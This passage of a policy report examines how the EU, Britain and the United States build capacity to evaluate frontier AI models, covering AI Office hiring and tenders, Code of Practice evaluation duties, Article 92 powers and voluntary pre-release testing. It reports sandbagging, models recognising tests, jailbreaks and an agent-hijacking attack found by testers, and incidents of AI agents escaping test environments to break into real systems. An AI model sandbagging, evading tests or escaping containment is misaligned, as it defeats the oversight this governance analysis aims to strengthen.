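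The centre has a leadership problem that more money would not solve. ABC News reports that it hired and lost a director within days in April 2026, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director. Specialists who could take more secure, better-paid jobs may reasonably hesitate to join.

### Advice to hire as Britain does

When the European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* added a statement to the chapter about what the AI Office would need to enforce it. They urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also recommended copying UK AISI by having in-house headhunters travel to California to meet candidates, paying technical staff much more, and recruiting faster.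 Otherwise, they warned, many of the best people would go to UK AISI. At least two AI Office employees did so in 2025, according to Transformer.

The safety unit has grown since then, but slowly. It had no head until December 2025, eighteen months after the AI Office opened (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, told the European Parliament that the unit had just over 40 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). When enforcement began in August, the safety and compliance units together had 71 people, and the Commission expected to add about 40 to the two units in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). Even if every new post went to the safety unit and nobody left, it would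 have a little over 80 people by the end of 2027.

The hiring rules have hardly changed since 2024. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises the new posts, which still depend on the 2027 budget. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass the EU's standard multiple-choice recruitment test. Successful candidates get a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to up to six years in total. Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring* lists almost the same conditions for the 2024 round, with take-home pay of roughly €4,200 to €6,200 a month, depending on experience and family.

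The AI Office has found scientific advice elsewhere, from a panel of 60 independent experts and a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. Abate's appointment was slow too. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant a year later.

### A €9 million tender

The AI Office also decided to buy outside help, and in spring 2025 it announced a €9.08 million tender. Its six lots cover five kinds of risk and an interface for testing agents. Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors for each risk hold workshops on how a model could cause harm and what thresholds to set. They then adapt public tests and write new ones that the Commission keeps private. The Commission can also order more complex work, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards. Potential bidders were still looking for partners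 that August, when a post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, advertised a webinar for them.

Two winners announced their contracts in the first week of February 2026. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its consortium will spend three years building risk models and benchmarks and assessing leading AI models. One of its partners, SecureBio (2026), will supply existing biology tests, write new ones and measure how well human experts do on them.

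Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the lot on sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) says the project began in January and runs to the end of 2028. Its tasks include running evaluations on request and building a toolkit for checking compliance. There is less public information about the other four lots, but FAR.AI says it will also try to break models' safeguards as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

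As of December 2026, no finished risk model, test or report from any of the lots appears to be public. The contractors may well be on schedule, since they have about two years left and the Commission wants to keep many of the tests private. But outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office had any usable new tests when its powers took effect in August, only seven months after Technopolis started work.

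The sums are also small. €9.08 million divided equally among six lots over three years is about €500,000 per lot per year. That would pay for several specialists at Commission salaries, but only about half of one seven-figure pay package at an AI company.

### Who pays the evaluator

A developer that pays for an evaluation can choose a different evaluator next time. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on such customers have an incentive to produce favourable results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) exaggerates when it argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators they have chosen, since UK AISI and CAISI have published tests of their own. The federation proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. An evaluator paid this way would have less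 to lose from reporting a bad result.

Public institutes avoid relying on developers for income, but they often buy tests from private suppliers. UK AISI awarded a £2.3 million contract in October 2024 to run a five-month fund for outside evaluations, according to Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site. In the United States, the data company Scale AI has published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

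Thurnherr and colleagues expect private organisations to be more flexible and to have more of the rare skills. They want public bodies to do more where a mistake could be very harmful and private evaluators have other incentives. A regulator could, for example, buy the questions from a company but have its own staff run the test and interpret the results. The regulator would need enough expertise to notice if the questions were too easy.

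The same people also move between laboratories and government. UK AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI and its chief scientist from Google DeepMind, while the AI Office's safety unit recruited from Google. Some UK AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages and describe their government work as a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times. An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company after leaving government may be reluctant to embarrass it. But a ban on recruits from the laboratories would exclude the people who know most about how companies build their models. UK AISI needs their knowledge because companies do not tell it how they train their best models.

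Evaluators' investments in AI companies are easier to deal with than their hopes of a future job at one. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, and the Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to its recruits. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had tested would help with the second problem, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

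A regulator that wants a more independent supplier may have few to choose from. UK AISI hired the French organisation SaferAI in October 2025 to review its risk methods. There was a single bid and no competition "for technical reasons", according to the notice on Find a Tender, another government procurement site. SaferAI also belongs to FAR.AI's group in the EU tender, and SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI when it won its European work. As with shared software, one supplier's mistake could affect several governments.

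### How long it takes

UK AISI had plenty of money, political support and freedom to set its own pay, yet it took almost two years from its announcement to reach about 90 technical staff. This suggests that evaluation capacity is slow to build even in favourable conditions. By April 2026, the institute was able to publish its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model.

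| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| UK AISI: from announcement to about 90 technical staff | 21 months |
| AI Office: from opening to a head of the safety unit | 18 months |
| AI Office: from announcing the tender to the start of work | 8 or 9 months |
| AI Office: from the 2026 job advert to the new staff starting | About 6 to 17 months, if the budget allows |

The illustrative calculation assumes that half the capacity is still usable. Building early then produces a net gain only if a government would otherwise need more than about 16 months to catch up. At Britain's pace of 21 months, the net gain is about 6 units. If contractors could do all the work within nine months, building early would produce a net loss of about 9 units. The premise therefore depends heavily on whether a government can hire outsiders when it needs them.

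A government can often buy a single test from an outside supplier, and more quickly than the EU did if it skips the competitive tender. But it still needs staff who can specify the work, judge its quality and defend the result in court. The few existing suppliers might also be unable to serve several governments that want tests in the same month. Governments that start later can copy others. UK AISI's Jade Leung visited Australia in 2025 to advise its government, and Australia opened its own centre the following year, though filling a centre with good evaluators takes much longer than opening one.

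AI is shortening some of these times. Models can now write much of the code for a test, so a small team can build in days what might once have taken weeks. But SecureBio still has to recruit human experts and have them attempt the questions, and faster coding does not speed up security vetting. It also gives developers no more reason to trust a new team with an unprotected model, and they have no legal duty to do so. If a regulator uses a company's model to write a test for that company's next model, someone also has to check that the test is not too easy.

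A government can start on the slower steps before it has a law to enforce. It can have evaluators vetted, negotiate access to models and let its staff build a record that developers and courts can examine.

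## How EU duties on the riskiest models depend on the state of the art in evaluation

The EU already has a law whose demands on AI companies depend partly on how good the world's evaluators are. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its computers secure.

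Article 55 requires evaluation methods to be both "standardised" and "state of the art", but names no test or pass mark. These two requirements can conflict, because a protocol becomes standard only after many evaluators have tried it and agreed on it, while the newest methods often come from a single research group. Companies may therefore have to choose between an agreed standard that lags behind the research and a newer method that no standard covers.

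### A duty that moves with the science

The European Commission's Code of Practice favours newer evaluation methods by having its signatories agree to evaluate their models at the "state of the art", defined as the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of the riskiest models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. If the Code required only best practice, companies could keep the standard low by all doing little. They have less control over the forefront of research, because universities, public institutes and independent evaluators also contribute to it. The Code's introduction accepts simpler methods where they can conclusively rule out a risk. For example, a model that fails basic chemistry questions probably does not need an elaborate test of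 its ability to design nerve agents.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press. X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 is binding, so a company that has not signed has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

If Article 55 had applied when GPT-3 came out, a tester could have met the standard by simply asking the model questions. After researchers discovered step-by-step prompting, the same test would have been inadequate, even though the law and the model had not changed.

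Under the Code, better evaluation methods can also create duties for models already on the market. Each provider gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has good reason to think the explanation no longer holds, and the Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one such reason. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged or the provider will release a more capable one within a month.

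A better test from UK AISI could therefore oblige an American company to reassess a model it sells in France. This strengthens the option-value argument, because public spending on evaluation research can tighten an existing EU duty without any new law.

The standard can also fall. Suppose models become so good at recognising tests that the best method for measuring their tendency to deceive stops working, and nobody finds a replacement. A provider that runs the best remaining test would still be at the forefront of the research and so would meet its duty to evaluate, even if the result is nearly worthless.

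The Code also allows a provider to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin, which must allow for weak elicitation and other errors. In theory, worse tests should mean wider margins and fewer releases. But the provider makes this judgement itself and does not need the AI Office's approval before release. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has an interim report and considers the provider to be acting in good faith. If a provider has allowed too little for uncertainty, the AI Office may not find out until the model is on the market.

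### What a full evaluation involves

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter sets the requirements for a full evaluation. A company training a model that is unusually good at biology, for example, can run quick automated tests during training that fall short of these requirements, but it has to run tests that meet them before release.

The company first has to show that its tests meet the Code's three standards of rigour. For internal validity, the Code's suggestions include using enough questions, repeating the test under different conditions and reading the transcripts. For external validity, the company can document how the test differs from the real world. For reproducibility, it can either have an independent team repeat the tests or give the AI Office enough data and code to do so.

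When eliciting the model's capabilities, the company's testers have to match both the skill of likely attackers and the way ordinary customers use the model. If customers will connect the biology model to a database of gene sequences, the testers should connect it too. The company also has to use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

How thoroughly the company has to test its safeguards depends on how much it relies on them. If the model can give instructions for making a dangerous virus, and the company justifies releasing it by saying a filter blocks those instructions, testers have to attack the filter. They might use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards, or train the model further so that the safeguards stop working. The company should also consider how likely the filter is to become less effective later.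 If the model couldn't give the instructions even without the filter, the filter matters much less.

The Code calls for qualified evaluators with suitable access to the model, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals. It gives at least 20 business days for most evaluations as an example, not a fixed minimum. That period includes the time to design or adapt the test, fix it and analyse the results. A study that compares people working with and without the model may well take longer.

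The Model Report must contain all the results that matter for understanding the risks, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample of five can miss rare faults. If a software bug spoils 40% of runs, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. If the bug spoils 5% of runs, the chance is about 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so routinely to catch the rarer faults.

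Apart from a few figures like these, Appendix 3 states most of its requirements in terms such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "at least state-of-the-art". An official can count five samples without much training, but needs to be a competent evaluator to judge whether the elicitation was good enough.

### When the search for an evaluator fails

Appendix 3 also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model. They must not depend on the provider for money, operations or management, and they need evaluation experience, expertise in the particular risk and good information security. The provider may not store or analyse the questions and answers from these tests without the evaluators' express permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the questions.

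The Code exempts a provider from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one. The second is when the provider looks early for qualified evaluators, promptly notifies any it identifies, and still fails to appoint one. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. In this second case, the provider must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions. If it still judges the risks acceptable, it can release the model without outside evaluation.

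A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the duty, because every company could search honestly for an evaluator, find none, go ahead without one and still comply with the Code.

A shortage of outside evaluators is quite possible. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that between 5 and 15 providers would have these duties. The Code names four risks that every provider must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If ten providers each release three models a year that need outside evaluation, and each risk needs its own evaluation, that makes 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 evaluations a year. A team that spends 20 business days on each can complete 11 in a 220-day working year, so the industry would need about 11 teams with no gaps between jobs. If all ten providers wanted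 to release a model in the same month, they would need 40 teams at once.

A company in a hurry might also prefer not to find an outside evaluator, because a call of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length takes eight weeks. Under the Code, companies commit to giving outside evaluators adequate access, time and resources, but no fee is set, so a company could advertise terms that few good evaluators would accept. The AI Office would have to examine the call to tell whether evaluators were scarce or the terms were poor.

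The exception still has a sensible purpose. Without it, a company could be barred from selling its product because the evaluation industry was too small, and the few available evaluators could charge almost anything. A stricter rule could let the AI Office send its own evaluators when a company can't find any, or limit the release to a few customers until someone has tested the model. The first option would need spare staff, which the AI Office does not appear to have.

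It is also unclear who counts as qualified. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026. The AI Office published its response in October and warned that its views might change as the field develops. A stricter standard would exclude weak evaluators, but fewer would then qualify, so more companies could use the exception. The AI Office can raise the standard without this side effect only if the number of good evaluators also grows.

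### Models that count as "similarly safe"

The exception for similarly safe models spares a provider from repeating work on a model that adds no new danger. The provider compares the new model with a "safe reference model" whose risks it has judged acceptable, or which was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in its behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

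A model that qualifies for every risk needs no outside evaluators before or after release, and its provider does not have to send updated reports every six months or publish a summary of them. These exemptions seem reasonable for a small, cheap model that is weaker than one already on sale, and they leave scarce evaluators free to test more dangerous models.

However, the exemption relies on what the Code calls "light-weight" benchmarks, which may be too imprecise for the purpose. Suppose the reference model has a true success rate of 60% and the new model 65%. On a 100-question benchmark, the new model would score no higher than the reference model about one time in four, if the two scores vary independently. If both models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark cannot distinguish them. The Code directs providers to allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors, but it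 also lets them disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk.

Many small increases could add up if each new model became the reference for the next. The Code limits this by requiring any reference model released since July 2025 to have completed the full assessment. The Code is unclear on whether an assessment shortened under the exemption counts as a full one.

A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed that process if the provider knows enough about it and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Better elicitation could later provide such grounds by revealing a dangerous ability. The provider would then have six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped on the newer model, which could apparently stay on sale in the meantime.

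### When the AI Office tests a model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own evaluation instead of relying on what providers and their chosen evaluators report. It can do this when a company's documents fall short or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from its scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and its request for access must give reasons and a deadline, according to the text published by the European Commission.

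The AI Office now has much more leverage when it asks for access to a model. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Since August, a provider that refuses access for an evaluation has risked a fine, whether or not the model is dangerous.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how these evaluations work, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the rules on fines.

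| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Demand the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its source code, its hosting systems and the same access as employees | The access must suit the aims of the evaluation |
| Logging | Make the provider switch off tools that could track the Commission's tests | Only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require |
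| Outside experts | Appoint them through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel, or by public tender | It must consider their ties to AI companies |
| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings | There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach |
| Fines | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |

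For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The AI Office's power over logging protects the test questions. A company that could watch the evaluation might learn what the AI Office was looking for and prepare its next model for it. But if an agent broke out of its test environment while the company's logs were off, investigators would have only the AI Office's records, so the AI Office would have to keep very good logs of its own.

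The rules on outside experts may be harder to apply. The Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier work evaluating models for the Commission. Neither automatically disqualifies the expert, but Appendix 3 gives developers a reason to hire the best independent evaluators, and each contract counts against those evaluators when the Commission wants them to check the same industry. A shortage of evaluators could therefore weaken both the companies' tests and the official ones.

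The Commission needs less proof to order interim measures than to impose a fine. A prima facie finding is enough, meaning that the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. A result like 24 tasks solved out of 40 might be too uncertain to justify a final decision but still help justify a temporary stop, if the possible damage was serious and other evidence also suggested a breach.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can hire outside lawyers and technical experts to read most of the Commission's file without redactions, as long as they keep the contents confidential. They would presumably look for faults like the misnamed file in the joint exercise. If the evidence came from a secret test, they might also see the questions, and the AI Office might then be reluctant to use that test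 again. If the Commission does impose a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers a "Simple request for information", with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

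Commission vice-president Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer.

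The question about outside evaluators is important for Appendix 3 because honest answers would help the AI Office find out whether companies give evaluators enough access to do the work, and whether companies that failed to find an evaluator had searched seriously.

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins before its powers began (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It sent formal requests for information in October. The Commission says its scientific panel also held a special meeting that month on models that escape human control. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has also asked whether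 the break-ins affected any EU-based organisations.

It is unclear whether the Commission has yet evaluated a model under Article 92. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. This suggests the Commission has not evaluated either company's models under Article 92 in these cases, but it may have tested other companies' models. The AI Office did test two models in the governments' joint exercise, but that was research on openly released models and had no legal consequences for their developers.

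The two investigations may not reveal much about how well the AI Office can test models. Both companies have disclosed the break-ins, so the main disputes will probably be over whether they took adequate precautions and whether the Act applies. An evaluation could still be useful evidence about the precautions. If a standard test would have shown that a model could escape from that kind of environment, the company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape.

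### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The companies' best defence is probably that the AI Act does not apply to research. Article 2(8) exempts research and development before a model's release, and Article 3(63) excludes models at that stage from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Article 55 cannot apply to a model outside that definition.

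The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. The Commission could argue that a test is a real-world test if it reaches real companies' systems, whatever the developer intended. The developer could reply that real-world testing means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and that an escape is an accident.

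The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But while a company that sells a model clearly has duties as its provider, it is unclear from the Act whether those duties cover what the company did before the sale. The answer may also differ between incidents, because the exclusion covers only models that are not yet on the market, and companies also test models they already sell.

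EU tech chief Virkkunen says the existing rules can deal with rogue systems (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). MLex reports that some legislators and legal experts are asking whether the law needs an update. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, whose signatories recognise that providers should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Commission can impose fines only for breaches of the Act or of the Commission's formal requests, though it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

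If the companies' reading of the Act is correct, the AI Office could demand access to models on sale but might have no right to test a more capable model that a company was still using only for research. Better tests and more evaluators would not give it that right. A court would have to read the Act more broadly, or legislators would have to change it.

### An open standard or a fixed list

Providers can fairly complain that they cannot know in advance what "state of the art" requires. Two competent evaluators may disagree about which method is at the forefront, and a new method may have faults that nobody has found yet. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if the case goes to court. Officials in 2031 could therefore be deciding whether a test from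 2026 was good enough, and would find it hard to ignore what researchers had learned since.

Signing the Code reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, because only a formal European standard would give companies a presumption of conformity.

A fixed list of tests would be clearer but would soon be of little use, because developers could train their models on the listed questions. A list written before the discovery of step-by-step prompting would also have let a company keep complying with a test that experts knew was too weak. The Code's introduction calls for interpreting the Code according to its purpose, because AI is developing so quickly. It also leaves room for companies to use more efficient methods if they can show that these provide equal or better safety.

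The providers' complaint is weaker where fines are concerned, because the Commission has to show intent or negligence. It would probably struggle to show negligence by a company that had chosen a recent, well-regarded method and recorded its reasons at the time. The Code already expects signatories to keep such records for the AI Office. Small companies have a better case, since they may not be able to afford staff who follow the research full time, although the Code simplifies some of their duties.

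A list of accepted evaluation methods with an expiry date could give providers much of the certainty they want. For example, the AI Office could publish a new list every six months, with methods for each risk, and promise not to fine a company for using them unless the company knew they did not work on its model. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended a slower schedule, with regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, to make it more predictable for providers. Between reviews, the AI Office would give continuous guidance, and there would be emergency updates in very rare cases. Evaluation methods can change a great deal in two years, so much of the plan's practical value would depend on the guidance.

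Somebody at the AI Office would have to know the research well enough to write it. In July 2025, the same experts warned that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" there, because the staff always had urgent deadlines. They proposed a separate unit for the task. The AI Office's scientific adviser and expert panel could now do some of this work. If nobody does it, the AI Office will often have to rely on the companies to explain the state of the art, and they have an interest in describing it as whatever they already do.

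## Voluntary testing before release as practice for mandatory oversight

The EU can fine a company that refuses to let officials test its model. Britain and the United States have to ask for access, and since 2024 several of the leading AI companies have agreed. One argument for voluntary testing is that it prepares both sides for mandatory oversight. Evaluators learn to test unreleased models, the two sides settle questions about secrecy in contracts, and companies get used to showing officials a model before they sell it. A later law could then build on these skills, contracts and habits. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the newest American scheme could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

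In the illustrative calculation, voluntary testing that works well as practice raises the share of early capacity that is still usable when a rule takes effect. The main objection is that a voluntary scheme may also make the rule less likely, because politicians can cite it when voters ask what they have done about AI.

### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. After the change of president, the institute became CAISI and renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

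By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that some were of advanced models that were still unreleased, though the total may also include tests done after release. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, so some of the experience has spread beyond CAISI's small staff.

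UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and each includes a commitment to work with the institute. A separate research partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications. Beaumont says developers keep cooperating because the institute's tests are rigorous and reproducible. Developers also get free security testing from people with government expertise, and presumably some goodwill.

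### What the testers found

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that they had tested before its release the previous month. The institutes examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. The model solved 13 of the 40 Cybench hacking puzzles and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference too small to rank them. To test the safeguards, the American testers tried jailbreaks that were already public, and most of them worked.

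The institutes called their findings preliminary and noted that they had limited time and resources. Anthropic was free to release the model whatever the institutes found, and the public could not read the results until about four weeks after the model went on sale.

In September 2025 OpenAI described a later, more in-depth test, in which CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI got early access to learn how the system was built, and attacked it after release. It found two new security flaws. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, they let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

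UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it versions of the model without safeguards and unreleased prototypes of the protective systems, and switched off individual defences so that the testers could attack the others separately. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports, some of which led to changes. Beaumont similarly reports that the institute found dozens of weaknesses in its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new "universal" jailbreaks that work on many different questions.

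This is impressive access, and regulators with legal powers might struggle to get such quick repairs. But both sides wanted the flaws fixed. A company is usually glad to hear about a flaw it can fix in a day. It would be much less pleased to hear that its model is too dangerous to sell, and none of the published cases had that result.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed a new testing scheme into effect on 2 June 2026. It covers one danger, AI-assisted hacking. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, it works as follows:

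1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides select together.

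Every step that involves a company is voluntary. The order also rules out reading its testing section as authority to require licensing or approval of new models. Even if the NSA found a model alarming, the order would not prevent the developer from releasing it on schedule.

The length of the access period was negotiated. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is close to the EU Code's 20 business days, and 14 would have been about half that.

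Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, although CAISI had announced its 40 evaluations a month earlier. The order never names CAISI and includes the Commerce Department only among those to be consulted. Some officials thought it gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

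This is a problem for the rehearsal claim, which assumes that the people who practised will do the work later. CAISI's contracts and experience are of limited use to an NSA team that designs a benchmark from scratch. But CAISI has a role in the administration's framework, and other agencies can learn from it through the TRAINS group, so the overlap may be larger than the order suggests.

### An unpublished framework

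The details of the scheme are in a separate framework, which the White House finished by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework is supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, the risk from dishonest insiders, protection of companies' intellectual property, and the choice of trusted partners. A future regulator could reuse practical terms like these.

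Few people can judge how good the terms are. An order keeps the benchmark and the threshold secret. The framework is not classified, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News, even though a coalition from the left and right had called for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects partly on competition grounds, because developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read about.

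Secrecy is easy to defend for the hacking tests and the pass mark, which might reveal what American intelligence considers dangerous, but harder to defend for the rules on insider risk or the qualifications of a trusted partner. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not see the reasoning behind the outcomes either. A later legislature could copy the framework into law, but almost nobody outside the scheme would have had a chance to criticise it.

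The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the further problem that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

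### Who CAISSI answers to

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. The centre still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, that summer. But a domestic regulator mainly needs practice publishing unwelcome findings about domestic companies, and the centre is getting little of that.

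By October the administration was also planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

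An Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News on 8 November found that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more of the attention and money it needs.

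There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone had, because the reports they would compare with later events are no longer published. UK AISI is also part of a government department and has kept publishing, so a ministry can evidently own a testing body without stopping its reports. The AP report mentions American crash tests as a contrast. The road safety agency runs cars into walls and publishes the data, so a carmaker's rivals and customers can see a bad result.

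A future American regulator that grew out of CAISI would inherit the centre's habits as well as its skills. If staff have learned to send results to their superiors and wait for a decision, a law giving them the power to fine companies would not make them independent. Congress would also have to decide who appoints the agency's head, who can dismiss them, and what the agency must publish.

### What practice with willing companies leaves out

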